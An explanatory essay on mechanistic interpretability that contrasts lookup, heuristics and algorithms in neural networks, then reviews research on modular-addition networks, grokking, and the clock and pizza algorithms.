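# Lookup, heuristics and algorithms in neural networks, and what interpretability should explain

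## What is the difference between looking up an answer, using rules of thumb and running an algorithm?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights, determine the output. Developers choose a training procedure and a large set of examples, and the procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the examples. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks trained this way to predict the next piece of a text. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, developers end up with a working system but no description of how it works.

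Interpretability is the study of what happens inside such networks. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reserve the word "mechanistic" for research into how a network solves a whole class of problems, rather than why it gave one particular output. They describe the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. Guessing a network's method from its outputs is risky because people and networks can reach the same answer in different ways. Some image classifiers, for example, have identified elephants by the texture of their skin and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them, which the correct labels alone would not reveal.

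A network can get the right answer by recalling it, by combining many partial rules, or by running a general procedure. Addition shows the difference well because we can write out all three methods in full.

### Three machines that add

Take the task of adding two whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 such problems.

The table machine stores one entry for every problem. To add 48 and 26, it finds the entry for that pair and prints the stored answer, 74. Its designer could cut the table to 5,050 entries by storing each pair once regardless of order, but this uses a fact about addition that the bare table does not contain.

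The rule machine scores every possible answer, and three partial rules raise some of the scores. The last-digit rule uses the 8 and the 6 to raise every answer that ends in 4, from 4 to 194. The rough-size rule rounds each number to the nearest multiple of five, adds the results, and raises every answer within four of that estimate. Here 50 + 25 gives 75, so the answers from 71 to 79 go up. The parity rule raises all even answers, since 48 and 26 are both even. Only 74 gains from all three rules, so the machine prints it. This works for all 10,000 problems because rounding changes each number by at most two, so the true sum is always among the nine answers that the rough-size rule raises, and those nine all end in different digits.

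The column machine adds the way children learn to at school. It adds the units digits, writes down the last digit of the result, carries a one if the result is ten or more, then does the same for each column to the left.

A tester who tries every problem gets the same answers from all three machines. They part ways once the tester changes something else.

| | Table machine | Rule machine | Column machine |
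|---|---|---|---|
| Cases to store, numbers below 100 | 10,000 | 545 | 100 digit sums and a carrying step |
| Cases to store, numbers below 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 40,505 | the same |
| One part removed | one entry: one problem fails | last-digit rule: four or five answers tie on every problem; parity rule: no change | carry from units to tens: 4,500 answers come out ten too small |
| 348 + 526, with no redesign | no entry | an even answer ending in 4, of unknown size | 874 |

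The rule machine's 545 cases are 100 pairs of last digits, 441 pairs of rounded numbers and four combinations of odd and even. For larger numbers, most of the growth in cases comes from the rough-size rule, whose pairs of rounded numbers increase almost as fast as the number of problems. The damaged column machine gets 4,500 answers wrong because 45 of the 100 pairs of units digits add up to ten or more. The kind of error is more informative here than the number of errors, because wrong answers that are always exactly ten too small point to a missing carry, and neither of the other machines would produce them.

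The column machine can add 348 + 526 only because it repeats its step until no columns are left. A version limited to two columns would run the same procedure on smaller numbers but fail on these. Similarly, a network with a fixed number of layers can run only a limited number of steps in one pass, so it may carry out a correct procedure and still fail on numbers beyond some length. Failure on longer numbers is therefore weaker evidence against an algorithm than it first seems.

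### Lookup, heuristic, algorithm, search

A lookup recalls the stored answer for a particular input. A heuristic is a simple rule that applies to some inputs and makes some answers more likely, but doesn't settle the answer alone. A bag of heuristics is a collection of many such rules whose separate contributions add up to an answer, with no overall procedure ordering them. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used the phrase in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* to describe how they found language models do arithmetic, and contrasted it with both memorisation and a robust algorithm.

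An algorithm is a procedure that gives the right answer for every input in its domain and is much shorter than a list of its cases. Without the condition on length, the table machine would qualify, since "find the entry and print it" always gives the right answer for problems in the table. The definition is limited to a domain because an algorithm such as column addition need not work on fractions.

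Search means generating possible actions or answers, evaluating them and choosing among them. To add 48 and 26, a fourth adding machine could propose 70, subtract 26, get 44 instead of 48, and try a higher number. A chess program searches when it plays out possible moves and compares the resulting positions. Search often uses the other methods too. Heuristics pick the candidates worth trying, and many chess programs finish the game from a stored table of solved endings. Finding an entry in a list is lookup, though people also call it searching.

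There is no sharp boundary between lookup, rules of thumb and algorithms. A rule that covers one case is a table entry. "48 and 26 give 74" covers one problem and "8 and 6 give a number ending in 4" covers a hundred, but they differ only in how many problems they cover. Algorithms can also contain tables, as column addition does with the 100 sums of single digits. The philosopher David Freeborn applies the same idea to networks in general in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026). Freeborn borrows Daniel Dennett's definition, by which a pattern in data is real if some finite description of it is more compact than listing the data and also predicts better than chance. A system that only memorises its training examples has compressed nothing, while one at the other extreme has a compact model of how the quantities in its domain depend on one another. Freeborn expects most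 real systems to fall in between. The neuroscientist David Marr drew a similar distinction in 1977, between problems with a compact theory and problems that only many interacting processes solve together.

Whether a collection of partial rules amounts to an algorithm can depend on how precise one of them is. The rule machine has a fair claim to be an algorithm by the definition above, because it has a proof of correctness and needs about a twentieth of the table's storage. It still looks like a bag of heuristics, since its rules run in no particular order and none uses another's result. It would lose its claim to be an algorithm if the rough-size rule rounded to the nearest ten instead of the nearest five. The true sum could then lie up to ten away from the estimate, so the rule would have to raise 21 answers, and two or three of them would share the right last digit.

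### A machine that converses from a table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined lookup on an enormous scale to argue against the view that being intelligent in conversation is just being able to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. That view descends from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

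Block considers all the conversations that someone could type in an hour. English has finitely many words, so the number is finite. A large and clever team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible, and records the list on tape. A person then types a sentence, A. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, chooses one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The person types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, and so on for the hour. Its replies are always sensible, so it is intelligent according to the view Block is attacking. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since one of the programmers has already thought of any good pun it makes.

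He concludes that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be intelligent and the other not, depending on the processing that links input to output. He compares this to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's play is brilliant, but it is not evidence of his own skill.

Block himself raises the obvious objection, which is the table's size. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation takes a hundred, the table needs 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. In a related objection, the artificial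 intelligence pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that intelligence consists in avoiding exponential growth in search. Adding their condition to the definition of intelligence would exclude the table, but Block replies that this gives up the argument, because the amended definition refers to what goes on inside the machine.

No physical device could hold a list of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, so a system that can converse sensibly for an hour on any topic must have compressed something. This rules out a pure lookup table as an explanation of a real network, though it doesn't settle the philosophical dispute. A mixture of lookup and other methods is still possible. Block suggests a smaller hybrid that need only do as well as ordinary, distractible people. It would combine a modest store of conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist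 in about 200 lines of code. That program scanned each remark for ranked keywords such as "father" or "everybody" and returned a stock question tied to the highest-ranked word. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100, and a table of all the answers fits easily into any modern network. A network that gets every one of these problems right could therefore be using a lookup table, rules of thumb or an algorithm.

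### What unseen and altered problems can show

Researchers train a network on some examples, the training data, and hold back others, the test data. They do this because networks can memorise a great deal, so a perfect score on the training data could come from pure lookup. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who gave networks with millions of parameters training examples with random labels, so there was no pattern to learn. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly. Networks of the same design also did well on unseen examples when the labels were real. A network's capacity for lookup therefore does not show that it uses lookup on structured data.

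Suppose that training covers 3,000 of the 10,000 sums. A network that only stored those 3,000 could not answer the other 7,000, so a network that gets them right has learned something more general than table entries. It may not have learned column addition, though, because partial rules learned from 3,000 sums would also cover nearly all the rest. Testing on held-out sums therefore distinguishes lookup from the other two methods, but does little to distinguish rules of thumb from an algorithm.

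To tell these methods apart, researchers need problems on which they would give different answers. They can use longer numbers in arithmetic problems, or change a feature that a general procedure would ignore. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an example from logic, based on studies by Kim and colleagues and by Valentino and colleagues. Language models were less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were implausible, such as premises that classed apples as vegetation and vegetation as institutions, than when an equally valid argument concerned apples and fruit. A procedure that responded only to logical form would treat the two arguments alike, so the models must also be responding to content.

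The same studies found a set of internal parts that processed the logical form correctly, but the content-based mechanisms outweighed them. A list of right and wrong answers would not have revealed those parts, because the output reflects only the combined effect of all the mechanisms.

### The parts of a language model

Almost all current language models are transformers, a network design that processes text in small units called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a number. Meta's Llama 3 8B treats each whole number from 0 to 1,000 as one token, so it receives the prompt "48+26=" as the four tokens "48", "+", "26" and "=".

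For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The list starts as a generic representation of the token by itself. Each layer in turn computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so what an early layer added can remain available to later ones.

Each layer has attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's. At each position, a head computes how well every earlier position matches a query, then copies in a mixture of information from those positions, weighted by the match. For example, the model predicts the answer to "48+26=" at the equals sign, whose stream at first contains nothing about 48 or 26, so attention heads have to bring that information over. The MLP works within one position at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons, each of which compares the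 incoming stream with a pattern in its weights and produces a single number, its activation, *a*. Each neuron's activation scales its own fixed list of output values, *v*, and the MLP adds the sum *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … to the stream.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit for "74", the more likely the model is to print 74.

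This design can support all three kinds of computation. A neuron whose pattern matches a single input works as a table entry, and a neuron with a broader pattern works as a heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues found a heuristic neuron in Llama 3 8B that is strongly active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. A multi-step algorithm can spread over several layers, with later parts using what earlier parts wrote to the residual stream. Researchers therefore can't tell from the architecture which kind of computation to expect.

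Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things at once, and that attention heads have the same problem. Researchers therefore often look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. The further the list of activations extends in that direction, the more strongly the network represents the property. A feature may involve many neurons, each of which may also take part in other features. A circuit is the subset of a network's parts that carries out a given task, such as subtracting two numbers.

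### Reading and changing internal values

A linear probe tests whether a layer's activations carry particular information. The researcher collects activations for many inputs, labels each input according to whether it has the property of interest, and trains a small classifier on them. The classifier learns a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*. For a new list of activations *x*, it computes *w* · *x* + *b* and predicts that the property is present if the result is positive and absent if it is negative. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain the information in a simple form, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe might detect the parity of a sum in a model's activations even though no later computation depends on parity.

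To find out what a network uses, researchers can replace an internal value with its value from another input and observe how the output changes, a method called activation patching. Nikankin and colleagues recorded a model's activations on an unrelated problem such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, then reran it with one part's activation replaced by the recorded one. They averaged the relative rise in the probability of 38 and the relative fall in the probability of 158. A large effect indicates that the part is important to the calculation.

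Patching can reveal a part's role only if the two problems differ in the respect that the part handles. For example, if a researcher patches the rule machine's last-digit rule while it solves 48 + 26, using values from 38 + 56, nothing changes because both sums end in 4. The rule then seems unnecessary, even though the machine can't solve the problem without it.

Ablation removes a part by setting its output to zero or to an average. If the average is taken over many arithmetic problems, the part still contributes what is common to all of them and loses only what was specific to this one. Removing the parity rule from the rule machine changes no answers, because the last-digit rule already determines whether the answer is odd or even. So when an ablation changes nothing, the part may do nothing, or another part may duplicate its work.

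### Concepts, facts and principles

Several writers have tried to classify the mechanisms that interpretability methods uncover. The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a network connects.

The lowest tier, conceptual understanding, requires features that each represent one thing across its many appearances. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to images of the bridge and to mentions of it in several languages, and its strongest activations occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was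 the bridge. This experiment is the strongest evidence because it shows that the feature affects the output and isn't just correlated with the subject.

The middle tier is state-of-the-world understanding, in which the network connects features into facts. For example, the weights of an MLP can link the feature for Michael Jordan to the feature for basketball. Beckmann and Queloz also include models that update such connections as a situation changes, such as a network that tracks the discs on an Othello board while it predicts legal moves. Their top tier is principled understanding, in which a compact circuit replaces many separate facts. Their best example is a small network that learned to add numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock face.

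The tiers only partly match the division into lookup, heuristics and algorithms. The top tier corresponds fairly well to running an algorithm, and the middle tier is lookup, at least where the facts are fixed. Beckmann and Queloz put verbatim recall of training text below all three tiers, together with word-sequence statistics and shallow heuristics. They therefore class a recited sentence about Jordan separately from a stored fact about Jordan, although the network retrieves both from its weights. The two differ in what triggers retrieval, since the recitation needs a particular string of words, while anything that activates the Jordan feature retrieves the fact, whatever the phrasing or language.

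More sophisticated mechanisms do not replace simpler ones. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, sometimes reinforcing and sometimes drowning out each other. A model can use two mechanisms to recall even a simple fact. When a prompt asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, words such as "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of sports in general, while his name separately raises the score of basketball and lowers the scores of other sports.

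The broadest evidence comes from Merullo and colleagues (2025), who measured how much a model's average error grows when its weights change slightly. Small changes to weights that matter on many kinds of input raise the average error steeply, while changes to weights that matter only in special cases barely affect it. When the researchers removed the second group, the model lost much of its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a text it was given. This is good evidence that one model contains both lookup and more general mechanisms, in partly separate weights. However, the method measures how often the model uses a weight, so a rarely used algorithm would look much like a memorised fact.

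If Beckmann and Queloz are right, it is useful to ask which mechanisms produce a given answer, and there is little point in asking whether a model as a whole memorises or reasons. On trust, they conclude that we cannot tell from a model's wide success on a task whether a compact mechanism or many shallow ones produced it.

Freeborn describes similar facts without ranking them in a hierarchy. Under his "fractured understanding" hypothesis, networks capture real regularities, but their competence is usually spread over many fragments, each reliable in its own area, and the variables they represent often don't match the domain's natural variables. He works from small, well-defined cases in geometry, algebra and games, and leaves language models aside as a harder problem.

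Ordinary addition shows the main weakness of the tiers. Beckmann and Queloz cite the mechanisms that language models use for addition both as circuits that support principled understanding and as an example of many independent heuristics working side by side. The rule machine would be just as hard for them to classify. It unifies 10,000 facts with a few hundred cases, as a principle should, but its partial rules never combine into a single procedure.

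## What does it look like when a network learns an algorithm?

Beckmann and Queloz's best example of principled understanding, the small network that adds numbers around a circle, comes from research on modular addition. In modular addition, numbers start again from 0 when they reach a fixed limit, much as the hours do on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) set the limit at 113 and trained a one-layer transformer to read two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems (113 × 113) and learned to answer almost all the others. The researchers then used its weights and activations to work out how it did so.

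### Adding by rotation

The network turns numbers into angles. On a clock face, the hours are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which points in the same direction as 30°, or one o'clock. Because a full turn ends in the same direction it started, the method needs no separate step to subtract 12.

For 113 numbers, the angle of a number *n* is *wn* radians, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k* is the frequency, or how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. At frequency 14, for example, numbers eight apart land at almost the same point. The network stores each number as the coordinates of its point on the circle, cos(*wn*) and sin(*wn*), which researchers call a Fourier feature. These coordinates come from the embedding, the table that supplies each token's initial residual stream. The algorithm therefore begins with a lookup, but the table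 has one row per number instead of one per problem.

The next step is to add the two angles using only their coordinates. Two identities from school trigonometry do this:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score, using a third identity:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) sin(*wc*)

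A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only when *a*+*b*−*c* is a multiple of 113, so *c* is the right answer. The values cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) don't depend on *a* or *b*, so the network can store them as fixed weights in its output layer.

For example, 10 + 3 = 1 on a clock. The coordinates of 10 are (0.5, −0.866) and those of 3 are (0, 1). The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.866, 0.5) lies at 30°, which is the position of 1, so the score for 1 is 0.866² + 0.5² = 1. Its neighbours 0 and 2 both score 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

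With twelve numbers, the right answer scores 0.134 higher than the nearest wrong one. With 113 numbers, the points are much closer together, and the nearest wrong answer scores cos(2π/113) = 0.9985, so the gap is only about 0.0015. Changing the frequency doesn't widen the gap. It changes only which wrong answer is nearest. At frequency 14, it is the answer eight away, since 8 × 14 = 112, one short of 113.

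A second frequency can separate answers that score almost the same at the first. The answer eight away scores −0.99 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. The closest rival is then the answer sixteen away, which scores 0.994 at frequency 14 and 0.962 at frequency 35, but only −0.65 at frequency 52. The network used five frequencies. If they all count equally, the correct answer's lead grows as follows.

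| Frequencies added together | Score of the right answer | Best wrong answer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 2 | 1.955 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 3 | 2.466 | 0.53 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 2.59 | 2.41 |

The lead matters because a gap of 2.3 between two logits makes one answer ten times as likely as the other. The network would need very large weights to reach that gap with one frequency, because it would have to multiply its scores by about 1,500. With all five frequencies, it hardly has to multiply them at all.

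The final step resembles the rule machine, since each frequency favours a whole family of answers and only the right one is favoured by all of them. But the five scores come from a single formula, and it is easy to prove that the right answer always scores highest, so the procedure is an algorithm by the definition used earlier.

### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

If the network adds by rotation, its weights should contain waves of a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves, to the embedding. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably large, and five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) also appeared in the later parts of the network. Attention patterns, neuron activations and logits also rose and fell in regular waves. As with a probe, finding these waves doesn't show that the network uses them.

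The output weights, which map neurons to logits, form a matrix with 113 rows and 512 columns, but almost all of it reduces to ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies. Projecting the neurons' activations onto each direction gives a nearly pure wave in *a*+*b*, as the angle-addition identities predict. That wave accounts for between 93% and 98% of the variance.

The third piece of evidence is how the network multiplies. The identities need products such as cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*), but a transformer mostly adds. An attention head at the equals sign divides its attention between *a* and *b*, and the share that goes to *a* is close to one half plus a wave in *a* minus the same wave in *b*. The head multiplies this share by the information it copies from *a*, which is also a wave, so its output contains products of waves. Two of the four heads work this way. The other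 two have opposite attention patterns that cancel out, and together they only strengthen the coordinates in the residual stream. Most neurons fit the same account, with products of waves at a single frequency explaining over 85% of the variance in activation for 433 of the 512.

The researchers then tested this explanation by changing the network and measuring its loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. Lower loss is better, and a network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73.

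| Change to the trained network | Loss on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of those formulas that are waves in *a*+*b* | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten output directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten output directions | 5.27 |

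The last row is the most convincing. Removing ten directions out of 512 made the network worse than uniform guessing, while removing everything else halved its loss. Most of the other percentage differences matter less than they seem to, because they reflect the network's confidence in answers it already gets right. The simplified account also leaves out a connection that carries information past the neurons. Removing it roughly quadrupled the loss, but the researchers ignored it because accuracy did not change.

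Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same procedure. Each used three or four frequencies, which differed between networks. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, warn against reading too much into the word "algorithm" here. The network uses stored weights to approximate the equations numerically, and unlike a program that implements them, it cannot switch to another modulus. This is right, but being unable to switch only limits which problems the procedure can handle, as a fixed number of columns does for column addition.

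### From lookup to algorithm during training

The network took time to learn to add by rotation. It soon got every training problem right but still failed on unseen ones. Its accuracy on unseen problems rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump grokking, after Robert Heinlein's word for deep understanding. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. Beckmann and Queloz recount that one of the researchers discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

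Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the final algorithm to build two progress measures for the long flat stretch, when accuracy doesn't show what is happening inside the network. Restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the logits, to measure how well the network would do using the algorithm alone. Excluded loss, computed on the training problems, removes those five frequencies and keeps the rest. Removing them would barely affect a memorised table, which would spread over all the frequencies, but would make the rotation algorithm fail completely.

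In the first 1,400 epochs, training loss and excluded loss both fell, so the network was memorising. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the ordinary losses on training and unseen problems hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network still answered the training problems correctly, but it increasingly relied on the rotation algorithm to do so. The loss on unseen problems collapsed only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, while the total size of the weights fell sharply.

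The jump in accuracy therefore came after the network had built the algorithm, during a period that Nanda and colleagues call cleanup. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended this analysis to other group operations, attributes the delay to interference. The remnants of the memorised solution add noise to the logits, and the algorithm can't determine the answers until that noise shrinks.

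The progress measures are hard to use in practice because researchers need to know which frequencies the finished network will use. Nanda and colleagues suggest computing excluded loss for all 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. This avoids the problem for modular addition, but not for tasks whose algorithm nobody knows. Nanda and colleagues also have no way to predict when the jump will come.

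### Why training abandons a table that works

Training can replace a method that already gets every training problem right. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute this to weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises large weights. Even when every training answer is right, a network can reduce its loss further by enlarging its logits, which makes it more confident. Larger logits normally need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore favours the circuit that gives the largest logits for a given size of weights, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient circuit.

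"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" proposes that grokking needs a circuit that generalises and another that only memorises, with the generalising circuit more efficient but slower to learn. The memorising circuit appears first, and training gradually shifts weight to the generalising one. The paper tests this in a simulation with two fixed tables, one correct on all problems and the other correct only on the training problems. Training could change only the strength of each table. The simulation showed grokking when all the conditions held. When the generalising table was less efficient, the loss on unseen problems never fell, and when both tables strengthened at the same speed, generalisation was not delayed. The simulation shows that the conditions are sufficient for grokking, but because both of its circuits are tables, it does not explain why a real algorithm would be more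 efficient.

Whether the general procedure is more efficient than memorising should depend on the number of training examples. A memorising circuit must store something new for every example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while a procedure that already gives the right answer for a new example doesn't have to change. Memorising should therefore be more efficient with very few examples, and the general procedure should be more efficient above some critical number. This leads to predictions that the researchers could test, mostly on addition modulo 113.

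The researchers first measured how large the weights had to be to produce logits of a given size, separately for memorisation and for the algorithm. They trained some networks on random labels, so that those networks could only memorise. They trained others on large datasets to get networks that used only the algorithm, and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the algorithm's waves. The memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, and the others did not. However, the size needed varied a lot between runs with different random starting weights, and some memorising networks needed smaller weights than the algorithm did.

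The theory also predicts that a network can lose an algorithm it has learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the problems until they generalised, then continued training them on only a small part of the same problems. When that part had fewer than a certain number of examples, accuracy on the problems left out fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. They call this loss ungrokking. The threshold was the same for all strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new examples, but here the researchers only removed examples. This is the best evidence for the theory because few other accounts of grokking predict it.

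Near the critical number of training examples, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so the theory allows a network to end up with a mixture of them but doesn't require it. At least six of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples (12% to 16% of all problems) ended with partial accuracy on unseen problems, including one at 83%.

Weight decay can't be the whole cause, because researchers have also observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent, the method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the loss, is itself slightly biased toward more efficient solutions. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) reproduces grokking without weight decay in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Whether and when the jump comes in this model depends on the starting weights, the strength of the pattern and the number of examples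 relative to the size of the input.

It is less clear why the general circuit takes so long to form. Varma and colleagues list this as an open puzzle, and *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) still calls the length of the delay unexplained before proposing its own theory. In *Let Me Grok for You* (2025), Xu, Ni and colleagues trained a small, weak network until it had learned part of a task, then copied its embedding into a larger network before training that one. The larger network generalised without the usual delay, which suggests that learning a good representation of the inputs is the slow part.

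A network can also generalise without this delay. Maltoni and Ferrara taught a small transformer to add binary numbers by training it on three quarters of all possible problems, and it generalised within 50 epochs. When they replaced the answers with random ones, the same network took 1,000 epochs to memorise 88% of them. Memorising was slower than generalising here, so Varma and colleagues' theory would not predict a delay.

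Another open question is why training produces waves. *Progress measures* shows that some networks add with waves, but not why gradual changes to random weights lead to this method. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks from the start of training to the final algorithm. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that existing theories of this process assume from the start that the weights are waves, which is part of what they should explain. It instead tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training problems.

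### The clock and the pizza

Networks can learn different algorithms for the same task. The five networks that Nanda and colleagues studied all learned to add angles, but *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes networks that learned another method. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, meaning that the equals sign always received the same mixture of the two numbers. All of them learned the task and many placed the numbers on circles, but the networks with constant attention used the circles differently. Zhong and colleagues call the angle-adding algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza.

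With constant attention, a head can't multiply information about *a* by information about *b*. It can only average the two points on the circle, which gives the point halfway between them. Using the rules for adding two cosines or two sines, the coordinates of this midpoint are

cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × ( cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2) )

The part in brackets points at half the angle of the right answer. The factor in front sets the length of the vector and, when negative, reverses its direction. So the midpoints of all pairs of numbers with the same sum lie on one straight line through the centre of the circle. The midpoints for each answer lie in two thin opposite slices, which gives the algorithm its name.

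To get from the slice to the answer, the network has to double the angle, which also removes the difference between the two opposite directions. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| stays within 0.17 of cos 2*t* for every *t*. A typical neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so two neurons that receive *x* and −*x* have outputs that add up to |*x*|.

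In the clock sum 10 + 3, the midpoint of (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1) is (0.25, 0.067), which lies at 15°, half the correct answer's angle of 30°. The difference between the absolute values of the midpoint's coordinates is 0.25 − 0.067 = 0.183, which serves as the cosine. Rotating the midpoint clockwise by 45° and repeating the calculation gives 0.095, which serves as the sine. The point (0.183, 0.095) lies at about 27°, and the nearest hour is 1.

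The pizza algorithm's score for each answer *c* is approximately |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the two numbers. When the numbers lie opposite each other, the factor is zero and the method fails. For 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 on a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of both pairs is the exact centre, so no later step can distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle of 59, but some come close.

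Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the algorithms apart. They measured how much of the variation in the correct answer's logit remained among problems with the same distance between *a* and *b*. The result was 0.17 for a network with constant attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention, where low values suggest the pizza algorithm. They also tested whether a small change to the representation of *a* affected the logits in the same way as a small change to that of *b*. It should in the pizza algorithm, which uses only the average of the two representations, but generally not in the clock algorithm. The similarity was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the one with ordinary attention.

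Next they reduced the embedding to a single circle and compared the constant-attention network's logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 75%. With one circle the network got 33% of the problems right, and it failed at particular distances between the two numbers, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles it got 91% right, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to get every problem right.

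Zhong and colleagues also trained networks between the two designs by mixing constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention grew, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Some networks near the boundary seemed to be hybrids, which can use some circles as clocks and others as pizzas. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that met a strict test for circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The others had patterns such as lines or twisted three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study.

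The networks in these comparisons were all trained on the same task and answered every unseen problem correctly, but small differences in their design determined which algorithm they learned.

### One algorithm or several?

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found a less sharp contrast between clock and pizza. In a clock, all pairs with the same sum should end up at the same point on the edge of a circle. In a pizza, they spread along a line, so the points for all pairs fill a disc. The published clock network also showed a disc, and its logits also depended on the distance between the two numbers. A simple network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding their representations first, had a clearly different, ring-shaped geometry. The clock and pizza formulas are different algorithms,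 but the network that served as the example of a clock does not fully match the clock formula.

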